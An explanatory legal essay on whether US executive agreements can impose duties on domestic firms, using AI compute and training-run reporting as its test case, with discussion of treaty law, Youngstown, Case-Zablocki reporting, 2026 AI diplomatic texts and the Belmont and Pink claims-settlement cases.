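# Can a US executive agreement bind domestic firms? Enforceability in US courts and the case of AI compute and training reports

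## Treaties, executive agreements and what it means to bind a firm

An executive agreement is an international agreement that binds the United States but that the President did not submit to the Senate as a treaty. The Constitution provides for treaties, which need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but does not mention executive agreements. Officials have made them since 1792, when Congress authorized the Postmaster General to arrange the exchange of mail with foreign postmasters. They now far outnumber treaties and cover trade, military bases, nuclear cooperation, fisheries and the claims of US citizens against foreign governments.

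Many of these agreements place obligations only on governments. The harder case is an agreement that private companies would have to carry out. Suppose the President signs an agreement in which each side promises that its AI developers will report their compute (the computing power, counted in operations, that they use to train or run a model) and their training runs (the computations that produce a model from data). The developers are private companies that did not sign the agreement. For it to "bind" one of them, a rule of US law must require the company to report, and an agency or court must have the power to act if it refuses.

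### Bound abroad, enforceable at home

An agreement that binds the United States under international law is often not enforceable against a company in a US court. In *International Law and Agreements* (2023), Mulligan, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service (the research office of the US Congress), explains that this is because international law generally lets each country decide how to carry out its commitments at home. If an agreement needs a statute and Congress never passes one, the United States may be in breach of its obligation to the other country, but the companies have broken no law. On the international side, the Supreme Court wrote in the *Head Money Cases* (1884) that a treaty depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor" of the governments that made it.

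Congress can also require companies to report information to the government even if no foreign state has asked for it, so a company learns little about its duties from the existence of an agreement.

### The kinds of agreement

The word "treaty" has two meanings. In international law it covers every binding agreement between states. In US law it means only an agreement made under Article II of the Constitution, which is the sense used here. The executive branch negotiates and signs such a treaty, the Senate consents to it by a two-thirds vote (often on conditions), and the President then ratifies it. The Treaty of Versailles failed in March 1920 even though the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor.

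Every other binding agreement is an executive agreement, and lawyers sort these by the source of the President's authority to make them.

A *congressional-executive agreement* is an international agreement that Congress authorizes or approves by statute, which takes a simple majority in each house. Congress may pass the statute in advance, as it did with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which authorizes data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. Or it may approve a finished text, as it did with the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2020. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on whether the Constitution allows such an agreement in place of a treaty. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement challenged it on this ground, a federal appeals court held that the choice of form was a political question that it could not decide. Scholars still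 argue about how far these agreements can replace treaties, but a study of the treaty power that the U.S. Senate printed in 2001 describes their constitutionality as apparently well established.

An *executive agreement pursuant to a treaty* relies on a treaty the Senate has already consented to. Base agreements are the usual example. A security treaty lets the United States keep forces in a country, and later agreements settle the details. In *Wilson v. Girard* (1957), the Supreme Court gave effect to one such agreement with Japan. Disputes tend to be about whether the treaty covers the later agreement.

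The remaining type is the *sole executive agreement*, which the President makes using constitutional powers alone. Presidents have cited the general executive power, the command of the armed forces, the power to receive ambassadors and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Mulligan's examples are the Litvinov Assignment of 1933, in which the Soviet Union transferred to the United States claims to property it had nationalized, and the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the war in Vietnam. The Supreme Court has recognized the power to make such agreements mainly where Presidents settled claims with foreign states.

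Reasonable observers will sometimes classify the same agreement differently, and some agreements have several sources of authority, according to a draft chapter on executive agreements in the ALI Adviser. The chapter was written for the restatement of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practitioners that publishes the Adviser. All three kinds of agreement bind the United States abroad to the same degree, but the differences between them matter domestically.

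### How common each kind is

The Senate's study gives the number of agreements the United States concluded in each fifty-year period up to 1989. The last column is calculated from these numbers.

| Period | Treaties | Executive agreements | Executive share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1789–1839 | 60 | 27 | 31 percent |
| 1839–1889 | 215 | 238 | 53 percent |
| 1889–1939 | 524 | 917 | 64 percent |
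| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 94 percent |

In the first half-century, treaties outnumbered executive agreements by more than two to one. In the last period, there were more than sixteen executive agreements for every treaty. "Concluded" means signed, so the totals include agreements that never entered into force. Part of the growth after 1973 may also come from officials counting agency-level agreements that earlier tallies left out, and the State Department stopped compiling comprehensive data of this kind after 1989. These limits don't change the overall pattern much. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) cites a 2020 empirical study which found that well over ninety percent of US international agreements since the late 1930s were executive agreements.

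An agreement on AI reporting would therefore probably be an executive agreement, and the kind matters a good deal. Congress usually has some part in such agreements. The Senate's study cites research on the agreements of 1946 to 1972, which found that 88.3 percent rested at least partly on statute, 6.2 percent on treaties, and 5.5 percent on executive authority alone.

A statute can authorize the President to make an agreement without authorizing him to impose duties on companies or individuals. For example, a statute that lets the President promise foreign aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine" supports an agreement but requires nothing of private parties. The 88.3 percent is therefore not the share of agreements that courts can enforce against companies.

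### The Supremacy Clause

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, determines which federal rules prevail over state law and bind judges across the country. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts* lists these as the Constitution, the laws of the United States and treaties. The clause does not mention executive agreements.

The omission matters little for a congressional-executive agreement, because the statute that authorizes or approves it is itself law. An agreement made under a treaty can draw its legal authority from the treaty. A sole executive agreement has neither a statute nor a treaty behind it. According to Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements*, most judges and scholars at first thought such agreements did not become the law of the land. The Supreme Court later let them displace state law, relying mainly on the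 Constitution's grant of foreign relations power to the national government.

Clark (2007), in *Domesticating Sole Executive Agreements*, disputes that move because each source of law on the list requires the Senate to act together with someone else. Letting the President override existing legal rights by signing an agreement with a foreign government would remove that safeguard. Clark does not deny that Presidents may use sole agreements to carry out powers they already hold, but he objects to treating the agreement itself as a new source of federal power. A government would be doing that if it sued a company for breach of a sole executive agreement and cited no other legal authority.

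Even on the Court's more generous view, sole executive agreements have limits. The Senate's study reports that courts have let them override state law, but that what authority exists seems to indicate they cannot override an earlier act of Congress. A self-executing treaty has more force, because if it truly conflicts with a federal statute, the later of the two prevails.

### Self-execution

Courts directly enforce a treaty provision only if it is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without a further act of Congress. Otherwise Congress must pass implementing legislation, a statute that turns the international promise into domestic rules. Lawyers have understood this since *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), as Bradley (2009) explains in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) and added that a presidential memorandum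 could not make a non-self-executing treaty enforceable in domestic courts without authorization from Congress.

Courts decide whether a treaty provision is self-executing mostly from its text. One federal appeals court found that a clause saying domestic courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements is self-executing. A clause that leaves further steps to the governments tends not to be. The Senate can also settle the point by consenting to a treaty on the understanding that a provision is not self-executing.

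Some subjects seem to need a statute whatever the treaty's text says. Lower courts have held or suggested that no treaty can by itself spend public money, raise taxes or create criminal liability, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. One appeals court wrote that treaty rules which "penalize individuals" need domestic legislation before they have any effect. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question directly, though many courts and commentators share this view. A duty to report has little force without a penalty for not reporting or for reporting false figures. If that penalty is criminal, these decisions suggest that even a treaty with the Senate's consent could not create it by itself.

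Lawyers disagree about the domestic legal status of a provision that is not self-executing. Some treat it as supreme law that creates no rights a court can enforce, and others say it has no domestic status at all. A third group holds that nobody can sue under it but that a defendant may still invoke it, for instance against a criminal charge. Under all of these views, the government lacks a ready way to sue a company for failing to do what the provision describes.

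The doctrine of self-execution fits executive agreements awkwardly. In *Medellín*, the Court described a treaty that conveys an intention to be self-executing and "is ratified on these terms", but a sole executive agreement never goes to the Senate, where such terms could be set. Mulligan also applies the distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing provisions to executive agreements, and notes that many of their provisions are in the second group.

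The protection of migratory birds is an example of a treaty that binds private parties through a statute. The United States signed a convention with Britain in 1916 to protect birds that fly between the United States and Canada. Congress then passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which forbids people to kill, capture or sell the birds. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld the statute and ruled that Congress may legislate to carry out a valid treaty. Some scholars doubt that this reasoning extends to executive agreements. If it does not, Congress would need to rely on another constitutional power to carry out such an agreement.

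### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on whether the President can give a company orders without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened the steel industry, and President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the large mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held that the President could not seize private property without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The case did not involve an international agreement, but it is the closest thing to a general rule on presidential orders to private firms.

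Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on the majority opinion. Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on what Congress has done.

- *Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.* Presidential power is at its maximum. A firm will usually have to comply, and its best argument is that the statute does not reach so far. That argument can win: in February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute on emergency control of foreign transactions, does not authorize tariffs.
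- *Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it.* Jackson called this a "zone of twilight". A firm has a real case here and no certainty of winning, since a court may read long silence from Congress as consent.
- *Congress has forbidden it, expressly or by implication.* Presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". A firm should win unless the Constitution gives the matter to the President alone.

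In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned claims against Iran, the Supreme Court described the categories as a spectrum running from explicit congressional authorization to explicit prohibition. It thought this especially apt for responses to international crises that Congress could not have foreseen in detail. The approach helps Presidents when Congress has neither clearly authorized nor clearly prohibited an action, but they have almost never succeeded against an explicit prohibition. The Congressional Research Service finds only one case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Court appears to have upheld a President's refusal to follow a foreign policy statute. That case concerned the power to recognize foreign states, which is very different from demanding a private company's records.

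Jackson's test depends on what Congress has done. A foreign government's signature does not by itself move an order to a US company from one category to another, though it may bring the order within a practice that Congress has long accepted.

### The order of the questions

A lawyer asked whether an agreement on compute and training reports can reach a US developer would work through these questions:

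1. Does the instrument bind the United States at all, and if so, does it rest on a statute, a treaty or the President's own powers?
2. What have courts done with comparable agreements? They have upheld some settlements of private claims, refused to enforce other commitments, and let some agreements displace state law.
3. How did earlier agreements that depended on information from US companies get it?
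4. Does any existing statute let an agency demand compute or training reports?
5. If an agency issues such a rule, what objections could a firm raise against it?
6. If no statute will carry the duty, how much can the government obtain through voluntary accords, contracts and licence conditions?

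## Sorting the instrument: whether it binds, and on what authority

Governments sign many texts together that create no legal obligation. They call them declarations, joint statements or understandings, but newspapers tend to call them all agreements. A company's lawyer therefore first has to determine whether a text is binding. A nonbinding text cannot displace state law or be enforced in a US court, and it gives an agency no new power over a company. If the text binds the United States, the lawyer then has to find out what authority the President had to make it.

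The executive branch has written criteria for deciding whether an instrument is binding, and since 2023 it has had to publish the legal authority it relies on for many agreements.

### The five criteria

*Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), codified at 22 CFR part 181, sets out the State Department's test for whether an undertaking is an international agreement. The undertaking must meet the first four criteria, while the fifth is only evidence of whether it qualifies.

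1. *Parties and intent.* Each party must be a state, a state agency or an intergovernmental organization, and the parties must intend to bind themselves legally, under international law.
2. *Significance.* Minor undertakings do not count, even if officials wrote them in legal language.
3. *Specificity.* The text must be precise enough that someone could judge whether a party has performed.
4. *Two or more parties.* A President's promise to send money to earthquake victims abroad may be important, but it is not an agreement.
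5. *Form.* If a text lacks the usual final clauses, signatures or entry-into-force date, the parties may not have meant to bind themselves.

Whether a text binds depends mainly on the parties' intent. The regulation's example of a text with political weight but no legal force is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a long and careful document on security in Europe. Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are far vaguer, but they bind because the parties intended them to. The title does not determine whether a text binds, so a memorandum of understanding or an exchange of letters can be a binding agreement.

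An agreement on compute and training reports would easily pass the significance test, since the Department's examples of significant arrangements include continuing cooperation in which governments exchange information or pool data. Specificity would depend on the drafting. A promise to report every training run above a stated number of operations within thirty days would probably be specific enough, but a promise to be "transparent about large training runs" probably would not. Even a very precise text would normally be non-binding if it said that it created no legal obligations.

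State Department lawyers, usually the Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs, decide whether an arrangement is a binding international agreement. They look at substance, so an arrangement between the Commerce Department and a foreign ministry can bind the United States just as one between two presidents can. They also treat a technical annex as part of the main agreement if that agreement already spells out what the annex will contain. If the main text is general and the specific commitments come in a later document, that document may be a separate agreement. This could easily happen with AI reporting, where the parties might promise "reports" in the main text and leave the thresholds to experts.

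The first criterion also excludes the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, because companies are not states.

### What the executive has to disclose

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because members thought that Presidents were making commitments abroad without telling them. The Act originally gave the Secretary of State sixty days after an agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. Congress rewrote it in December 2022. Under the current version, in the U.S. Code, under *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, the Secretary must send three things to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month:

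- the text of every international agreement that officials signed or concluded in the previous month, and of every "qualifying" nonbinding instrument;
- a detailed description of the legal authority for each one, down to the article, section and subsection, with an explanation if the authority is the President's own power under Article II of the Constitution;
- a list of those that took effect in the previous month, and a statement of any new or amended statute or regulation that the executive expects to need in order to carry them out fully.

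The statement about new law is the most useful part for a company. If the Department reports that it needs a new statute to make developers hand over training data, it has more or less conceded that existing law does not require them to do so. An answer of "none" may mean either that the executive thinks it already has the power or that the agreement requires nothing of companies.

The 2022 amendments covered nonbinding instruments for the first time. Such an instrument qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to the Secretary in April 2025 to ask for the text of the arrangements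 under which El Salvador detained people whom the United States had removed. The Secretary sent the diplomatic notes to Congress the following month.

The Department's factors for "significant impact" include whether a nonbinding instrument affects the rights or responsibilities of people in the United States and whether it requires changes to US law. Yet under the Code of Federal Regulations' definition, such an instrument creates no rights or obligations. The two are consistent if the effect comes later, when an agency uses an existing statute, or Congress passes a new one, to keep a political promise the President made to another government. A company therefore has reason to pay attention to a nonbinding text, but the legal question is about the statute.

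The public does not see every instrument. The Act exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Under the State Department's regulation, the Department usually will not send Congress instruments that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, provided the government makes them public within thirty days. Agreements that contain classified information go to Congress in a classified annex and are not posted on the website. An agreement about the largest training runs might well contain classified information.

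For everything else the Department has 120 days to publish, but it has sometimes missed that deadline. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, recommended among other things that the Department make its reporting more timely and complete. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online magazine on national security law, is suing the Department over late and missing texts. In August a federal court in Washington rejected most of the government's arguments for dismissing the case, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company's failure to find an agreement on the Department's website is therefore weak evidence that no agreement exists.

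The delay would not help the company in court either. Under the regulation, failing to follow the reporting procedures does not affect an agreement's validity or give anyone a right to sue. The *Lawfare* suit relies on the Act's publication duty, and a win would get the publisher documents but would not undo any agreement.

### How to read the statement of authority

The State Department first records the authority for an agreement in an internal file. *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, sets out the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 department circular. Officials need written authorization before they negotiate a significant agreement, or even explore one with a foreign government. Authorization to negotiate does not by itself allow them to sign. They submit the request as a memorandum to the Secretary or a delegate, and must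 attach a legal memorandum that thoroughly discusses the authority for the agreement.

The request must also indicate whether the commitment is likely to require a "significant regulatory action", meaning a major agency rule, and whether officials have arranged to consult the White House budget office about it. An agreement on compute reports would very likely need such a rule unless Congress legislated, so government lawyers would have to consider domestic implementation before anyone signed. They do not normally publish these memoranda.

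The manual accepts the three familiar bases for an executive agreement (a treaty, a statute or the President's own powers), alone or in combination, and lists eight considerations for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement:

1. how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
2. whether the parties intend it to affect state laws;
3. whether it can take effect without further legislation;
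4. past US practice with similar agreements;
5. what Congress prefers;
6. how formal the agreement should be;
7. how long it will last, and how quickly the government needs it;
8. general international practice.

The manual does not rank these factors or explain how to weigh them, which leaves the executive a lot of room. The third matters most for AI reporting. A firmer limit is that agreements resting on the President's own authority must not be inconsistent with legislation that Congress has validly enacted.

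The public sees the shorter statement under the Case-Zablocki Act. The Congressional Research Service reviewed a selection of the Department's published statements, covering October 2023 to July 2026, and found that the Department relies most on statutes and least on existing treaties. It also found that the statements contain little explanation. When the Department cites both a statute and Article II, it doesn't explain whether it thinks either would be enough alone. When it cites a statute that doesn't mention international agreements, it generally doesn't explain how it reads the statute.

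| Authority the Department cites | Examples | What a company should do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A statute, often with Article II | Vehicle safety standards with Saudi Arabia; traveler information with Romania | Read the statute. It may authorize the agreement, a duty on companies, both or neither. |
| A treaty, usually with another source | Cooperation with Ecuador against smuggling at sea; tests of chemical laboratories | Check that the treaty covers the later agreement, and look for a statute that carries it out. |
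| Article II alone | A security agreement with Ukraine; the Board of Peace | Ask which law would impose the duty, because the statement does not supply one. |
| Article II, for a nonbinding instrument | A memorandum with Iran of June 2026; a political understanding on military AI | Look for later rules or statutes. The text itself imposes no duty. |

For nonbinding instruments, the Department always cites the President's authority to represent the nation and communicate with foreign governments, which few people would dispute. Citing the "conduct of foreign relations" as authority for a binding agreement is a much more ambitious claim, because those words do not appear in Article II and the Supreme Court has said little about how far such a power goes. A company that sees only those words cited has reason to suspect that the government has no statute to rely on, though it may simply not have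 cited one.

### Can a majority of Congress replace two thirds of the Senate?

Congress approves some agreements by vote, and opponents then object that the President should have sought a two-thirds vote in the Senate instead. This debate was most active in the mid-1990s, after Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization.

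Ackerman and Golove (1995) argue in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* that the two methods are interchangeable, though they concede that this was not the original practice. They date the change to around the end of the Second World War, when the two-thirds rule was unpopular because the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. In 1945 the House voted to amend the Constitution so that majorities of both houses could approve treaties. The Senate never passed the amendment but accepted the practice, and that same year Congress approved US membership of the International Monetary Fund by ordinary statute. Ackerman and Golove regard this settlement as a real change in the Constitution.

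Tribe (1995), in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, objected that the Constitution sets out its own procedure for amendment and that this did not follow it. He also thought the interchangeable reading made the Treaty Clause pointless, since the framers would have had no reason to require two thirds of the Senate if a President could get the same result with a simple majority of each house. The two-thirds rule protects a minority of states, and a procedure that avoids it removes that protection.

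One answer comes from the Constitution's text. Article I forbids states to make any "Treaty" but lets them make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The ALI Adviser points out that the framers may therefore have thought of treaties as only one kind of international agreement. But this does not show which agreements need Senate approval. Tribe, arguing the other side, accepted that some agreements are not treaties but never produced a clear rule for telling them apart.

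Hathaway's *Treaties' End* (2008) compared treaties and congressional-executive agreements from 1980 to 2000 and found no principle that explained which subjects were handled by which method. Trade went to both houses and human rights went to the Senate, mostly because of old political fights. She concluded that the government could and should use congressional-executive agreements for nearly everything. One of her reasons, important here, is that a single statute can approve the agreement and also write its duties into US law, whereas a treaty that is not self-executing needs the Senate's consent and then a separate act of both houses.

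Yoo (2001), in *Laws as Treaties?*, took a middle position. He argued that both houses must act on subjects the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign commerce, and that treaties remain necessary for subjects outside Congress's powers.

The dispute has had one serious test in court. NAFTA passed the House by 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38, five short of two thirds of the senators voting. The Made in the USA Foundation and the steelworkers' union sued, arguing that NAFTA was a treaty and was therefore invalid without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A trial court in Alabama ruled for the government on the merits in 1999. In *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), the appeals court threw out that ruling and ordered the case dismissed. The judges reasoned that the Constitution does not define which agreements need the Senate's consent, that they had no workable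 standard for deciding it, and that a ruling against a trade agreement years after it took effect could do serious harm abroad. They limited the decision to commercial agreements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

This means that no higher court has ruled that NAFTA was constitutional. The existing judgment is that courts will not decide the question. Arguments about the Senate's role would do little to help a company resist a duty to report anyway. If Congress passed a statute requiring AI developers to report, the statute would rest on Congress's power over commerce, which does not depend on any agreement, so the company could win the argument about the agreement and still have to file the report.

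### Trade deals since 2020

Trade used to be the clearest case. Congress set negotiating goals in advance, the President negotiated an agreement, and both houses voted on it, as with the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, approved in 2020. The last statute setting up this process expired in July 2021. Presidents have kept making trade deals since then, but the legal authority for them is much harder to identify.

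Neither the January 2020 "Phase One" agreement between the United States and China nor the 2023 critical minerals agreement with Japan went to Congress for a vote. Senior members of both tax-writing committees criticized the Japan agreement at the time. For economic agreements with Indo-Pacific countries, the Department relied only on the President's power to conduct foreign relations, even though the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. For an agricultural agreement with Israel and a vehicle safety agreement with Saudi Arabia, the Congressional Research Service found that the Department cited the Trade Representative's "general authority to negotiate and conclude agreements", together with executive orders. A sympathetic reader could take that phrase as a standing authorization, but it could also be read as a description of the Trade Representative's job.

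Congress has pushed back once with a statute. In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated a trade agreement with Taiwan as an executive agreement that needed no vote in Congress. Congress passed an act approving it anyway, and the act required the administration to share the texts of later agreements with Taiwan before concluding them. President Biden signed the act but stated that he would treat some of those requirements as nonbinding if they intruded on his power to negotiate. So the agreement could look like a sole executive agreement in June and, once the act had approved it, a congressional-executive agreement in August.

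The deals that the Trump administration has made since 2025 vary in whether they appear binding. The terms it published with the United Kingdom in May 2025 state that they are not legally binding. The agreements it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia that October have the form of binding agreements, with clauses on entry into force. In Manila in November 2026, Trump signed what he called a trade agreement with Thailand, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the document marked only a "substantial conclusion" of the talks and that officials were still settling details. Under the State Department's criteria, the document does not seem to bind yet.

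Many of these deals traded lower US tariffs for concessions, and the President had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. When the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that this statute does not authorize tariffs, the deals remained promises between governments, but the US side of the bargain lost its basis in domestic law. Something similar could happen to an AI agreement. The President might promise China reports from US developers, relying on an old statute, and a court might later hold that the statute does not authorize the government to require them. The United States would still owe China the reports but would have no lawful way to demand them from developers.

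### The restatement chapter of 2026

Restatements are the American Law Institute's attempts to set out the law in numbered rules. They are not law themselves, but judges often cite them. The American Law Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)* records that members approved a chapter on executive agreements and nonbinding instruments at the 2026 annual meeting, subject to amendments and editing. Lawyers may already cite it as the Institute's position. It has six sections:

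- § 321, the status of executive agreements in international law;
- § 322, agreements that Congress has authorized or approved;
- § 323, agreements under a treaty;
- § 324, agreements on the President's independent constitutional authority;
- § 325, nonbinding instruments;
- § 326, reporting, publication and coordination.

Sections 322 to 324 use the same three categories as the State Department's manual, so a lawyer can go straight from the Department's statement of authority to the matching section. Hathaway is one of the three scholars who drafted the sections.

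The Institute seems to have become more careful about interchangeability. Its previous restatement, in 1987, said the prevailing view was that a congressional-executive agreement could replace a treaty in every instance. The introductory note to the new chapter, which The ALI Adviser published before the vote, calls it "unclear and contested" which agreements must go to the Senate, and observes that Presidents and Congress have mostly worked this out between themselves. When courts get involved, they give a lot of weight to long practice that both branches have accepted. The note states more firmly that an executive agreement is lawful only if at least one of the three sources of authority supports it, expressly or by implication.

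That long practice favors the President on subjects such as claims settlement, which has two centuries of examples, but there is no practice of executive agreements on AI training runs.

### The AI texts of 2026

The United States made at least three new international commitments on AI in the autumn of 2026. Only the San Francisco Declaration has a full published text, so it is the easiest to classify.

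On November 15 the United States and nine other countries signed the declaration at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) printed the full text. The signatories call themselves "participants", the word diplomats usually choose to avoid "parties". They recognize, reaffirm and resolve, and they declare a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. The text has no "shall", no date of entry into force, no withdrawal procedure and no standard for measuring performance. The signatories do resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department's summary proposes five, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

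Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) called the declaration an agreement, but it is clearly a nonbinding instrument under 22 CFR part 181. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics had already faulted the initiative for being nonbinding. The declaration contains nothing on compute or training reports. The closest provision is a line on cooperation in enforcing the participants' "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which for a US company means the export controls and other rules that already apply to it. Anews also reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, but more signatures would not change the classification.

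The legal status of the US-China incident channel is less clear. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The American record is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). A fact sheet is one government's account of a meeting, so it is evidence that an understanding exists but poor evidence that either side meant to bind itself.

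A binding agreement can establish a communication channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 through a memorandum of understanding that both governments treated as binding, with a technical annex on the cables and equipment. The United States and China may yet make a similar agreement. But in mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. On that evidence, the two governments have made a political commitment to build a channel.

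It also shows how an agreement between governments can depend on companies it doesn't mention. Private developers run the US systems most likely to cause an incident. Unless a law lets Washington demand more, it can warn Beijing only about what those developers tell it, and the September understanding does not provide such a law.

As far as anyone has shown, the third commitment is oral. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two quite different versions of the rule from him. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. Rediff's *Humans Will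 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, for a third version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, without specifically mentioning the military.

An oral agreement can bind the United States, and if it meets the first four criteria, the Act requires officials to write it down and report it. If the accounts are accurate, this one fails on specificity, because the two sides do not describe the same undertaking. Nobody has claimed that they meant it to be legally binding, either. It is probably a nonbinding understanding, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the duty to put oral agreements into writing does not clearly extend to oral nonbinding instruments, so there may never be a text for the public to see. The exemption for instruments under Defense Department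 authorities might also apply, though the State Department did report the earlier multilateral understanding on military AI.

If the two governments did turn it into a binding agreement, it might require a treaty or an act of Congress. Since the Cold War, arms control law has required one or the other before the United States obliges itself to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Lawyers could argue about whether a rule on human control limits armaments. Either way, the duty would fall on the Pentagon and would reach a developer, if at all, through a term in a defense contract.

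Trump went further after the trip, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, which is the nearest thing so far to a promise that could reach companies. KJZZ reported on November 21 that the White House had given no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is a plan to negotiate and has no legal effect at home or abroad. If negotiators do produce a binding text, the Department will have to send it to Congress by the end of the month after signature, in a classified annex if it is classified. The public may not see the text until 120 days after it enters into force. Developers would want to read first the executive's statement of what new statutes or regulations it thinks are needed.

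## Presidential claims settlements and the deference to practice

Most of the agreements by which a President alone has changed private rights in the United States settled claims, which are demands for money or property by a US national against a foreign state, or by a foreign state against someone in the United States. For most of US history, a merchant whose cargo a foreign government had taken could rarely sue that government in a US court, so he asked the State Department to press for compensation. The Department could accept a partial payment on his behalf and give up the rest of his claim.

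*From Muddled to Medellin*, Nelson's 2009 legal history of sole executive agreements, describes one of the earliest. In 1793 a Dutch privateer seized an American schooner, the *Wilmington Packet*, and a Dutch tribunal on St. Martin let him keep the cargo. In 1799 President John Adams agreed to drop all further claims over it in exchange for 20,000 florins. Nelson regards this as an uncontroversial use of presidential power, since dealing with foreign governments on behalf of citizens is an ordinary part of diplomacy.

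The Supreme Court later upheld two settlements that affected parties had challenged. A 1933 agreement with the Soviet Union decided who got Russian money held in New York (*United States v. Belmont* and *United States v. Pink*), and a 1981 agreement with Iran stopped a US company from collecting a court judgment (*Dames & Moore v. Regan*). A government seeking to enforce a sole executive agreement on AI against a US developer would cite all three cases.

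### The Russian money in New York

In 1918 the Soviet government nationalized Russian companies and claimed everything they owned, including their bank accounts abroad. One of them, the Petrograd Metal Works, had an account with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The account held $25,438.48, according to the US government's petition to the Supreme Court, reproduced in the archive Lone Dissent. The United States did not recognize the Soviet government until 1933. Until then, US courts disregarded its decrees, so the money stayed in New York.

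When President Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet side promised not to pursue its claims against Americans and transferred them to the United States in the Litvinov Assignment. The US government agreed to tell the Soviets how much it collected. It then sued Belmont's executors for the deposit.

A federal trial court dismissed the suit because New York's public policy was against giving effect to confiscations, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in 1937. Justice George Sutherland, writing for six Justices, treated recognition, the opening of diplomatic relations and the assignment of claims as parts of one transaction, which the President could carry out without the Senate. He reasoned that all international agreements, not only treaties, must prevail over state law because the states have no power over foreign affairs.

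The holding was narrower than that reasoning. According to the syllabus of the Supreme Court's *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the deposit belonged to the United States "as between the United States and the depositary". Belmont's bank already owed the money, so the agreement determined who could collect it and created no new debt. A duty to compile and submit figures on training runs would be different, because it would require a company to do something it did not have to do before.

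*United States v. Pink* (1942) involved more money and more interested parties. The First Russian Insurance Company's New York branch opened in 1907 and did business until 1925, years after the Soviet government had nationalized the company. The state's Superintendent of Insurance then took over the assets and paid the domestic creditors. The case brief *United States v. Pink* puts the remainder at more than $1,000,000. New York's highest court directed the Superintendent to pay foreign creditors next and to give any surplus to the company's directors. Before the Superintendent had done so, Roosevelt recognized the Soviet Union, and the United States sued for the money.

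The Supreme Court again ruled for the government. Justice William Douglas wrote that New York's plan amounted to rejecting part of the policy behind recognition, and that no state may rewrite foreign policy to suit its own policies. He called the power to settle claims that stood in the way of recognition "a modest implied power of the President". In dissent, Chief Justice Harlan Stone found nothing in the 1933 documents to suggest that the two governments meant to put the United States in a better position than the Soviets had been in.

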